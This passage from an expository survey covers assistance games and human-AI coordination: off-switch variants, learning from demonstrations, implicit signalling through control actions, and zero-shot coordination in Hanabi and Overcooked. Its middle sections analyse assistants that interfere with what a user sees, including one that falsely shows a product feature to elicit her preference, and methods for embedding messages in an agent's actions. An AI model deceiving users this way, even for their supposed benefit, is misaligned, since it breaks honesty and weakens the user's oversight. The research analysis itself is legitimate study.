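Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate how little a robot may learn under this assumption. Suppose there are two possible goals. A person working alone would have $k$ equally good actions for the true goal and $m$ for the other, and the action she takes is good for both. If the robot's prior probability for the true goal is $p$, then even a robot that assumes she is perfectly rational ends up with a belief of

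$$\frac{mp}{mp + k(1-p)}.$$

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, $k$ is 1 and $m$ is 2, so the belief stays below one half whenever $p$ is below 1/3. Assuming the human is more rational doesn't help, because the same action is optimal for both goals. Other researchers worry that a robot that expects the human to signal depends too heavily on having the right model of her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot also responds more to her actions, which gives her more control.

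Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a larger game. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then starts from a random square and has to collect reward by itself. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest near a known point on the map, and only the human knows the weights. An expert demonstrator heads for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is.

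The instructive demonstrator instead chooses the path $\tau$ that maximizes

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the path, and $\phi_\theta$ is what the robot would expect from someone with weights $\theta$. The first term is the reward during the demonstration, the second penalizes paths that would mislead the robot, and the constant $\eta$ sets the balance between them. In one example, this demonstrator visited two separate areas of high reward, and the robot inferred a much more accurate map.

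The experiment tested both demonstrators on the same 500 random sets of weights. The instructive demonstrator did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true weights, the error in the inferred rewards, and the difference between the behavior implied by the inferred weights and that implied by the true weights. The improvements are unlikely to be due to chance (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 on every measure), but these statistics don't show how large they were. On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10.

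The robot learned most when it expected the human to be good but not perfect. If it expected random behavior, it learned nothing from her path. If it expected perfection, many sets of weights would have led to the same path, so her path couldn't show which set was hers. The human in these tests was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned, so the results show what a skilled teacher could gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will teach in this way, but the experiment doesn't test that.

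### Waiting as a message

An assistant can signal through its actions too. In the File Deletion game, the assistant's best policy is to run legacy code without asking the human and to ask first when the code is modern. A human who knows this policy can tell from being asked that the code is modern. Learning this raises her expected value of running the code from 2 to 5 if her operating system is version 2.0, and lowers it from −1 to −5 if it is version 1.0.

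Garber and colleagues describe waiting as a one-bit message, and show that the best use of this bit depends on what the human already knows. In a variant of their game, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code. The assistant sees the type of code, and running it has these payoffs:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
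| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, and she should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant should run type A without asking and wait only for type B, which she should stop on version 1.0 and allow on the others. The expected payoff is then (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, whereas an assistant that still asked every time would get 7/6. The assistant asks her less often when she has better information, because the extra digit is most useful for type B.

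### Hiding part of a list

Emmons and colleagues study assistants that can change what the human sees. In their main example, a user lists the ten versions of the software package CUDA that she could install. She can see which are available, but only the assistant can see which are compatible with her other software. The assistant can't write to her, but it can remove any versions from the list. She then picks one, and the pair earns a reward of 1 if that version is both available and compatible.

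The assistant should remove every incompatible version. At least one version is always compatible, so the shortened list is never empty, and any version she picks from it will work. If the full list had five versions and only two were compatible, picking from it at random would succeed 40% of the time. She doesn't need to know that the assistant has changed the list, since she would pick from it anyway.

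Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give her a more informative observation. They use "more informative" in Blackwell's sense. Removing any version from the list is therefore interference, because anyone with the full list could produce the shorter one by deleting the same entries. Yet every optimal policy pair in this game includes actions that interfere.

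This is consistent with the rule that extra information can't hurt a team, because the assistant uses information she doesn't have to decide what to remove. If it never removes anything, she can infer only that a listed version is available. If it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can also infer that a listed version is compatible. She loses some information, since she can't tell whether a missing version is unavailable or incompatible, but neither list is a garbling of the other once she knows the assistant's policy.

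Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares whole policies. An assistant's policy interferes if another one would have the same effect on the world and the reward but leave a human who knows the assistant's policy better informed. They prove that every game has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere in this sense. If the assistant switches to a more informative policy, the human can garble the new observations herself and act as before, so the pair loses nothing.

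| Assistant's situation | Optimal pair without interfering actions? | Optimal pair without an interfering policy? |
|---|---|---|
| No private information | Always exists | Always exists |
| Private information, no separate channel | Sometimes doesn't exist | Always exists |
| Private information and a free, wide channel | Always exists | Always exists |

In an example of the first row, an assistant tries to install a program on a machine with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment averages −1/2, so the human should skip it and get 0. If the assistant first turns logging on, she can run the experiment only when the installation worked, for an average of 1/2, so the best assistant reveals its own errors.

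The second definition can also count doing nothing as interference. If an assistant knows that a door is locked, it can show the human this by visibly trying the handle. Leaving the door alone has the same effect on the door but gives her less information.

### Showing a false choice to learn a preference

The theorem about policies assumes that the human plays her half of an optimal pair. If she instead picks what she likes best at each moment, an assistant may have a reason to interfere in both senses. Suppose she is choosing between two computers of different brands, both with ordinary processors. She gets 1 if she picks the brand she prefers. Later, the assistant has to choose between an ordinary machine and one with graphics chips. That choice is worth 10 if it matches her preference and 0 otherwise. Her preferences about brand and type of machine are independent, and she is equally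 likely to prefer either option in each case.

If the assistant shows her the true options, she picks her favorite brand and reveals nothing about her preference for graphics chips. The pair's average total is 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant falsely shows one computer as having a graphics chip, her choice reveals the preference that matters later. She then gets her favorite brand only half the time, but the average total rises to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

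An honest assistant could also achieve 10.5 if she and the assistant had agreed that her choosing the first computer means "I prefer graphics chips" and choosing the second means the opposite. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she would have to ignore her preference between the two computers. If she could tell the assistant what she wants, neither the agreement nor the false display would be necessary.

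They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, even if she is less certain. That reason doesn't apply to a user who takes the false display at face value. The assistant has deliberately given her a false belief, even though it did so for her benefit.

### The product-choice experiment

Showing a human less information can also be better when she makes errors. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which option is better. A human who follows the Boltzmann model of error with $\beta = 1$ gets 3.86 on average after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary. She does better with the summary because she always sees an expected difference of 4, whereas with the manual she often picks the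 wrong option when the difference is only 1.

Emmons and colleagues then simulated a game with both human error and private information. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and hides a fixed number of products, from 0 to 4. The human sees the first quality of the remaining products and chooses among them. The assistant's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second quality, counting any it can't see as 0.5. They ran 30,000 trials of each setting.

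In one set of trials, the assistant saw two of the second qualities and the human's reliability $\beta$ ranged from 0.01 to 100. At low $\beta$, the human chose almost at random, and the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which made the choice for her. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. In the other set, the number of second qualities the assistant saw ranged from none to all five. When it saw none, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff. The more qualities it saw, the more it gained by hiding products, up to a point.

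We can solve the extreme cases by hand. If $n$ products remain visible, the highest first quality among them averages $n/(n+1)$. If the assistant sees all five second qualities, the $n$ visible products have an average second quality of $(11-n)/12$.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees nothing, human picks the best she sees | Assistant sees all five, human picks the best she sees | Assistant sees all five, human picks at random |
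|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.383 | 1.083 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.417 | 1.167 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.417 | 1.250 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.333 | 1.333 |

If the two could pool everything they saw, they would get 1.477. With a reliable human, hiding two or three products closes more than half the gap between 1.333 and 1.477.

### What a separate channel changes

If the assistant in the CUDA example could tell the user which version to install, it would have no reason to change the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human and the assistant can each tell the other everything they have observed, with no loss of reward, then some optimal pair of policies involves no interference of either kind, and the human can take everything she sees at face value.

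Garber and colleagues point out that in an off-switch game, a channel that can carry everything the sender observes lets the receiver decide alone. Adding messages to a narrower channel never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make the assistant defer less. They construct games in which one additional message changes the best assistant's behaviour from always waiting to almost never waiting.

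Real messages take time and effort. In the tea-and-coffee game, the human signals coffee by reaching right, which lowers her reward by 0.1. Suppose she could say "coffee" instead and stay silent for tea. If speaking lowers her reward by more than 0.1, reaching is still the better signal.

Users can also misunderstand messages. Suppose two versions of CUDA are available and only one is compatible. If the user misunderstands the assistant's advice with probability $\varepsilon$ and then picks at random, the pair's expected payoff is $1 - \varepsilon/2$. If the assistant instead removes the incompatible version, the payoff is 1 whether or not she understands why it is missing. Emmons and colleagues expect assistants and users to misunderstand each other at times, so they think interference will matter even for assistants that can send text.

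Control theorists have had a similar argument about Witsenhausen's problem. John Doyle objected that engineers could often let the controllers communicate over a separate channel. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) discusses this objection and points out that no real channel is perfect. *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (2010) compares noisy signalling through the system with noisy signalling over a separate channel, keeping the weights on effort and error the same. Signalling through the system can do better by an arbitrarily large factor.

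### How much a controlled system can carry

Recent work measures how much information actions can carry while they also do their ordinary job. Chen and Gunduz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, study a controller that keeps a noisy system near a target while sending messages to someone who watches the system. If $J^*$ is the lowest possible control cost and the controller may exceed it by $V$, the *implicit channel capacity* is the highest rate at which it can send messages reliably. For a system with one state variable that both sides see exactly, the capacity in bits per step is

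$$C(V) = \frac12\log_2\left(1 + \frac{V}{J^* + gW/b^2}\right),$$

where $g$ is the weight on control effort, $W$ is the variance of the noise and $b$ is how strongly the control moves the state. If effort is free ($g = 0$), accepting a 10% higher cost allows one bit about every 15 steps. Doubling the cost allows one bit every two steps. The best method is to calculate the ordinary control action and add an independent random-looking signal that carries the message. This simple separation no longer holds when the observations are noisy.

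*Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Wu, Chen and Gündüz, 2025) works out the same trade-off for Markov decision processes and presents Act2Comm, a method that embeds messages in an agent's actions. In both 2025 papers, the message can be about anything. But in an assistance game, information is useful only if it changes what the partner does, so a higher communication rate isn't always better.

*The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) studies a setting closer to an assistance game. A leader and a follower steer a system together, but only the leader knows the target. At each step, the leader acts as though the follower's current estimate were the target, then adds a signal about the remaining error. The follower can calculate the first part and subtract it, which leaves the signal plus noise. As long as the signal keeps some minimum strength, the follower's error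 shrinks toward zero.

In simulations with four state variables, a leader working alone typically had more than twice the cost of a pair who both knew the target from the start. When the leader signalled the target to the follower, the cost was close to that of the informed pair. With a stronger early signal, the follower learned the target sooner, but the total cost rose because the signal also pushed the system off course.

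### How far the comparison with Witsenhausen goes

The leader's message is simple in one respect, because it is the target, which never changes. The human's goal in a basic assistance game is also fixed. By contrast, Witsenhausen's first controller has to choose its message as well as send it, because the second controller has to guess the position the first one chose.

The levels in Witsenhausen's problem exist because noise in the second controller's measurement blurs nearby positions together. The paperclip game has no noise, and it has three bins because the human has three actions. If she could make fractions of an item, she could make very slightly less than two staples and encode $\theta$ in the exact shortfall. The pair could then get as close as they liked to 69.28. The noise in Witsenhausen's problem prevents this encoding.

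The long dispute over linear rules also has no counterpart in an off-switch game, where the assistant chooses among three actions and the human between two. With finitely many observations and actions, a best pair of policies always exists and a computer can write it as a table, even if finding it takes a very long time.

The problems share actions that both affect the payoff and convey information, and a payoff that isn't jointly concave in the two policies. In the tea-and-coffee game, reaching right can mean coffee or tea, and either code is worth 0.95 if both players use it. If each player independently picks a code by flipping a coin, they get only 0.45, which is less than the 0.50 they would get without signalling.

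Some signals, such as the shortened list of versions, work without prior agreement, but others depend on it completely. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human sometimes stops choosing actions for their immediate reward and uses them to spell out a new policy for the assistant. She first plays a fixed sequence that marks the start of the message. On the ten-button drinks machine from earlier, she could then use the buttons as digits to enter a three-digit number for any of the thousand drinks. Assigning a drink to every button would take 30 presses, and the machine could follow the instructions only if it already had the same numbered list.

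## What separately trained partners converge to

A user can type orders into the drinks machine because she and the machine have the same numbered list. Partners who learn separately have no such list and can fail in two ways. They may settle on an equilibrium worse than the best one, like (B, B) in the file-format game. Or each may learn a good policy with its own training partner and then do badly with a new partner who gives the same signals different meanings.

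### Inferior equilibria in the File Deletion game

In the File Deletion game, the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and the human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Garber and colleagues analyze the best joint policy, which is worth 7/4, and caution that learning algorithms may behave differently if they fail to find such policies. Of the 36 deterministic policy pairs, seven are Nash equilibria. Each "or" in the table represents two of these equilibria.

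| Human on 1.0 | Human on 2.0 | Assistant with legacy code | Assistant with modern code | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Allow | Run | Wait | 7/4 |
| Allow | Press | Wait | Run or switch off | 3/4 |
| Allow | Allow | Run | Run or switch off | 1/2 |
| Press | Press | Run | Run or switch off | 1/2 |

The policy pairs worth 3/4 reverse the meaning of a question. The assistant asks only about legacy code, so the human allows it on version 1.0, where it works, and stops it on version 2.0. Given those answers, asking about modern code would be worth −5/2, so the assistant never asks about it. Each policy is a best response to the other, but the pair earns 1 less than it could.

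In the last two rows the assistant never asks, so the human's answers don't affect the payoff. Whether such an equilibrium is believable depends on what she would think if the assistant did ask. Let $q$ be the probability she would then assign to the code being legacy. Answering "allow" would be worth $3q - 5(1-q) = 8q - 5$ on version 1.0 and $5(1-q) - q = 5 - 6q$ on version 2.0. She would allow both if $q$ is between 5/8 and 5/6, so the equilibrium in the third row is believable if she would take a question as a sign that the code is probably legacy.

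Pressing the switch on both versions would require $q$ to be at most 5/8 and at least 5/6, which is impossible. Game theorists usually discard equilibria like the one in the last row for this reason. A learning algorithm can still get stuck there, because a human who never gets a question doesn't find out that her answer is bad.

The equilibrium the pair reaches can depend on how the assistant breaks ties. Suppose the two take turns choosing a best response, starting from each of the human's four policies, and the human keeps her current policy unless a change would help.

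| Human's first policy (1.0, 2.0) | Assistant waits when indifferent | Assistant doesn't wait when indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Press, allow | 7/4 | 7/4 |
| Allow, press | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Allow, allow | 7/4 | 1/2 |
| Press, press | 7/4 | 1/2 |

In the third row, if the human allows everything, running legacy code and asking about it are both worth 1, and all three options are worth 0 for modern code. An assistant that asks when indifferent therefore asks about both. The human's best response is to press on 1.0 and allow on 2.0, and the assistant then switches to running legacy code without asking. The two policies now form the optimal pair. An assistant that doesn't ask when indifferent asks about nothing, and neither it nor the human changes policy again.

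Averaged over the four starting points, the pair gets 3/2 with the deferential rule and 7/8 with the other. The deferential rule doesn't lower the payoff when the assistant applies it, since it only breaks ties. It doesn't help in the second row, where the assistant isn't indifferent about modern code.

The human could also help the pair reach the optimum by falling back on her prior if the assistant never asks her anything. She would then press on 1.0 and allow on 2.0, and the assistant's best response to that would bring the payoff to 7/4. Learners who start by choosing at random and adjust gradually also reach the optimum. Against an assistant that waits equally often with both kinds of code, the human learns to press on 1.0 and allow on 2.0. As she does, waiting becomes the best choice for modern code, while running remains the best choice for legacy code.

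### The climbing game

In the climbing game, starting at random leads learners away from the optimum. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the game as a test. Two agents repeatedly choose one of three actions each, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
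| $a_1$ | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best cell, $(a_0, b_0)$, is one of two deterministic equilibria. The other is $(a_1, b_1)$. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports five more equilibria in which the agents randomize.

An *independent learner* keeps a running average of the payoff from each of its own actions and takes no account of its partner. At first the partner explores at random, so the averages are:

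| Agent 1's action | Average payoff | Agent 2's action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | −6.3 | $b_0$ | −6.3 |
| $a_1$ | −7.7 | $b_1$ | −5.7 |
| $a_2$ | 3.7 | $b_2$ | 1.7 |

Both agents come to prefer their third action, and play first settles at $(a_2, b_2)$ for a payoff of 5. This isn't an equilibrium, because agent 2 can get 6 from $b_1$ while agent 1 keeps choosing $a_2$. Agent 2 eventually switches to $b_1$. Agent 1 then learns that $a_1$ yields 7 and switches too. Claus and Boutilier's learners made both switches and stayed at $(a_1, b_1)$.

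Both agents would have to switch at once to move on to the best cell. If agent 2 chooses $b_0$ with probability $p$ and $b_1$ otherwise, agent 1 expects $41p - 30$ from $a_0$ and $6 - 6p$ from $a_2$. So trying $a_0$ for the payoff of 11 is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 36/47, or about 77%, and a partner who has settled on $b_1$ tries $b_0$ only occasionally. *On Centralized Critics* (below) and other later work call such a best cell a "shadowed equilibrium", because the penalties around it hide it.

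Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that observe their partner's actions and learn the payoff of every joint action. These did little better than independent learners. They learned that a payoff of 11 was available, but they still chose actions by their expected payoff against the partner's usual behavior, which is roughly what an independent learner's averages measure.

In the related penalty game, two cells of the payoff table are worth 10 and a safe one is worth 2, but partners who aim for different 10s are penalized. With a penalty of 100, each action aimed at a 10 averages −30 against a random partner, while the safe action averages 0.67. The learners found a cell worth 10 less often as the penalty grew.

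Newer methods have the same difficulty. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained agents on the climbing game with critics, which estimate how good the agents' actions are. In one version, each agent's critic received only that agent's actions, and in the other, a central critic received both agents' actions. Over 50 runs of each version, both agents settled on their third action. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test and reports that many algorithms fail to stay at the optimum.

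### What theory guarantees

Claus and Boutilier show that the probability of their learners playing a deterministic equilibrium approaches 1 if the learning rate falls at a suitable speed, every action keeps some chance of being selected, and exploration fades to zero. The result doesn't determine which equilibrium the learners reach. As exploration fades, each later move toward a better cell also takes longer, and Claus and Boutilier doubt that the guarantee has much practical value in complicated games.

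Learners that follow a *policy gradient* repeatedly adjust their action probabilities in the direction that raises the expected payoff. Both agents have the same expected payoff $J(\pi^H, \pi^A)$, so when each follows the slope of $J$ in its own probabilities, their combined adjustment follows the slope of $J$ as a whole. With exact slopes and small enough steps, the payoff never falls. In a one-round game, $J$ is also linear in each agent's own probabilities, so an agent that can't raise the payoff with a small change can't raise it with a large one. Any point where learning stops in such a game is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

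Nothing in this argument makes it the best equilibrium. In the file-format game, where the agents pick A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 16q - 6, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 16p - 6.$$

Adding them shows that $p + q$ grows when it is above 3/4 and shrinks when it is below. Learners that start above 3/4 end at (A, A), worth 10, and those that start below it end at (B, B), worth 6. If the starting probabilities are uniformly random, 9/32 of pairs, or about 28%, end up with the worse format. If the payoff met Radner's conditions, there would be no second, worse outcome where learners could settle.

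Games with many steps are harder to analyze, partly because an agent learns nothing about situations that never arise. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that an agent whose partner has a fixed policy faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so the guarantees of single-agent learning apply. If the partner is also learning, the agent's problem changes over time and those guarantees no longer hold. Garrido-Merchán also notes that noisy independent learners tend to pick the equilibrium that is safer against a partner's deviations over the one with the higher reward, as in the climbing game.

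### Good conventions that don't match

Suppose one human and assistant have learned the File Deletion pair worth 7/4, another human and assistant have learned a pair worth 3/4, and the humans then swap assistants.

| | Assistant asks only about modern code | Assistant asks only about legacy code |
|---|---|---|
| **Human takes a question to mean modern code** | 7/4 | −1/4 |
| **Human takes a question to mean legacy code** | −3/4 | 3/4 |

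*Self-play* is the score of partners who trained together, and *cross-play* is the score of partners from separate training runs. Here self-play averages 5/4 and cross-play averages −1/2. Both cross-play pairs would do better if the assistant switched itself off.

*Zero-shot coordination* is the task of doing well with a new partner at the first meeting. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together learn to pull the same one of the nine, and they get 1 every time. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They should instead pull the tenth lever,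 the only one that stands out, because they would then match every time and get 0.9.

Other-Play is a training method that finds this answer. It starts from the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabeling its states, actions and observations that leave everything else the same. In each training game, the agent's partner follows the same policy under a random relabeling $\phi$, and the agent learns to maximize

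$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right].$$

Relabeling can swap any of the nine equal levers with any other, so choosing one of them scores 1/9. It never changes the tenth lever, so choosing that one scores 0.9. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the partner's designer can't do better with another method.

They then tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. The maximum score is 25. For each method, they trained 12 agents with different random seeds and network designs. SAD was the best learning method for the game at the time. The auxiliary task in the table trains an agent to predict whether its own cards are playable.

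| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Without Other-Play, one agent used a hint about the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play rules out codes that depend on a particular color, because the colors are interchangeable, but it still allows other private codes. One agent trained with it learned to use a hint about any color to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works however the colors are relabeled.

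Other-Play avoids arbitrary conventions, but it also can't create one when the pair needs it. In the tea-and-coffee game, tea and coffee are interchangeable, so under Other-Play the partner reads any signal backward half the time. The best policy is then never to signal, although an agreed code would give almost twice the payoff. Other-Play has no effect in the File Deletion game, because its payoffs have no symmetries.

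*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) presents a method whose basic version learns no conventions. In three-player Hanabi it scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, compared with 23.98 and 17.36 for Other-Play. Giving up conventions lowered the self-play score by more than three points but let agents play almost as well with partners from separate training runs as with their own.

### A simpler method, and a check on the tests

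More recent work gets similar results with ordinary training. Learning algorithms often include an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for making unpredictable choices. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the bonus is large enough, idealized gradient learning reaches the same joint policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. Partners from separate runs then coordinate as well as partners trained together. Unlike Other-Play, the method doesn't need a list of the symmetries.

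Their example is a one-round game:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary learners settle on action 1 or action 2 and score 2 with their own partner, but they average 0 when paired with partners from many separate runs. With a large bonus, they all learn to favor action 3. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, this change occurred at a bonus weight $\alpha$ between 1.0 and 1.2.

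We can locate it more precisely by hand. If one agent's probability of picking action 1 exceeds its probability of picking action 2 by a small $\delta$, its partner gains $4\delta$ by choosing 1 over 2. The partner responds with a difference of about $4x\delta/\alpha$, where $x$ is the probability of each of these actions when they are equally likely. The imbalance therefore shrinks if $\alpha > 4x$, which holds above $\alpha \approx 1.10$. Near that point, each agent chooses action 3 about 45% of the time. To remove the remaining randomness, Forkel and colleagues have the trained agents always take their most probable action, which raises the payoff to 1.

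In Hanabi, a standard algorithm with a bonus weight of 0.05 had higher cross-play scores than every earlier specialized method. In Overcooked, a cooking game, cross-play could keep improving up to a weight of 0.50, while Forkel and colleagues know of no earlier work that used more than 0.1. But in Yokai, a newer cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make every run agree led to very poor play.

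Nearly all these cross-play scores come from one research group running the same program several times with different random seeds, whereas real developers would write their own programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by building 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, with different network designs and training details. They trained eight agents with each version and dropped the 11 versions whose agents played badly even with the partners they trained with. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. The test covers one game and one method, and the same team wrote every version, so programs from independent developers might still differ more.

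### People as partners

People learn their habits outside the AI's training and don't follow anyone's training method. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) explains why this matters more in cooperation than in competition. An AI that expects perfect play from an opponent only benefits from the opponent's mistakes. But if it expects perfect play from a partner, it may choose an option that is worth 8 when the partner replies correctly, and get 1 because the partner replies wrongly.

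They built a simplified version of Overcooked to test this. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, serve it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. In one kitchen, the human is near a dish and a finished soup, and the AI faces a pot that needs another onion. Because of the layout, the most efficient plan is for the human to fetch the onion while the AI delivers the soup. A person will often pick up the dish in front of her instead. An AI that expects the efficient plan also goes to get a dish, and nobody fetches the onion.

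Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half the data to train a model that imitates people, then trained an agent to cooperate with that model. A second imitation model, trained on the other half, served as the test partner. Agents that had trained only with copies of themselves, or with a population of other agents, did extremely well together. With the test partner, they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people, while the agent trained with the human model did much better. The pattern was the same with real players in most kitchens, though weaker.

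A bad model of the partner can be worse than having no model. A planning algorithm that relied on an imperfect model of the human often got stuck and did much worse than one that had the exact model.

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board-game club to play Hanabi with two agents they knew nothing about. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with the best existing self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Even the better average is well below the 22 points that agents trained with Other-Play scored with each other.

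### A human who ignores why the assistant asked

Garber and colleagues think the human who draws no conclusion from the assistant's question is realistic. They cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand usually reason only one or two steps ahead about each other. But the people in these experiments, unlike that human, at least react to what their partner does.

In the File Deletion game, such a human helps the pair. She presses on 1.0 and allows on 2.0 whatever the assistant does, so the assistant's best response leads straight to 7/4 and the inferior equilibria disappear. In other games her policy fits the assistant's less well, which is how better information for her can lower the payoff. In Garber and colleagues' example, the state has a number and a letter, all six combinations are equally likely, and the assistant sees only the letter. The action has these payoffs:

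| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | +1 | +1 |
| **2** | +2 | −3 |
| **3** | −4 | −4 |

If the human sees the exact number, she allows the action only for 1, because the action averages −1/2 for 2. The assistant's best response is to ask every time, and the expected payoff is 1/3. Now suppose she can tell only whether the number is 3. If it isn't, she allows the action because it averages 1/4. The assistant asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and the expected payoff rises to (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

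A human who sees the exact number could also get 1/2. She would have to understand that a question means A and allow the action for 2 as well as 1. But if the assistant currently asks about everything, she learns nothing from a question, so her best response is to allow the action only for 1, even if she reasons perfectly. The pair worth 1/3 is a Nash equilibrium, and two perfectly rational partners who improve their policies one at a time would stay there.

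### Training together

Training partners together prevents mismatched conventions between them. SAD agents score about 24 out of 25 in Hanabi with the partner they trained with. Emmons and colleagues cite an experiment by Woodward and colleagues (2020) in which neural networks trained on an assistance game developed ways to share information and to ask and answer questions.

Training partners separately doesn't guarantee that they converge to a good equilibrium, as the climbing game shows. Claus and Boutilier had some success with optimistic agents, which judged an action partly by the best payoff it could bring if the partner cooperated. Pure optimism failed in the penalty game, because two cells of the payoff table are worth 10 and the agents couldn't tell which one to aim for. When they also weighed how likely the partner was to choose the matching action, they reached a cell worth 10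 every time.

The larger obstacle with people is that nobody can play as many games as such training requires. Developers have to use a model of the person instead, as Carroll and colleagues did, and later AssistanceZero's developers in Minecraft. The assistant then learns to fit the model, so it fits the person only as well as the model does.

### Varied partners and quick adaptation

Training with many kinds of partner should make an agent rely less on any one convention, but the evidence is mixed. Training with a population didn't produce good cross-play in Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, and Carroll and colleagues' population-trained agents did badly when paired with their human model. A large population can still lack variety if all its members learn similar habits.

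*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) had more success by training its agent with partners that deliberately use different conventions. In a test with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen, people scored an average of 3.25 with an expert human partner, and its agent was the only one of four to beat that average (p = 0.045).

Even a varied set of partners may all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. An agent had trained with many partners who all made onion soup, though in different ways. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent added onions and the result was worthless. This failure matters especially for assistance games, where the assistant doesn't know the user's goal.

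Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also find that partner diversity is often insufficient. Their method creates virtual versions of a game by blocking some of its states, so the agent experiences many kinds of imperfect partner. On several benchmarks, it did better with unfamiliar partners, including people.

An agent can try to infer what kind of partner it has instead of preparing for every kind. *CooT* (2025) trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to adapt to a new partner from a few earlier games without further training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds inference about the partner's intentions to population training. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case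 in which the partner is sometimes out of sight. Its agent infers where the partner is and how it tends to behave, and had the highest average score on all three of the paper's benchmarks.

Adapting to a partner is easier when mistakes lose little reward. Claus and Boutilier tested two learners on a game where matching gives a reward of 10 and failing to match gives 0. The agents learned to coordinate within about 50 rounds, and settled on each of the two possible conventions about half the time. By contrast, in the climbing game, a single failed attempt to reach the best cell can bring a penalty of 30.

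### Agreement and messages

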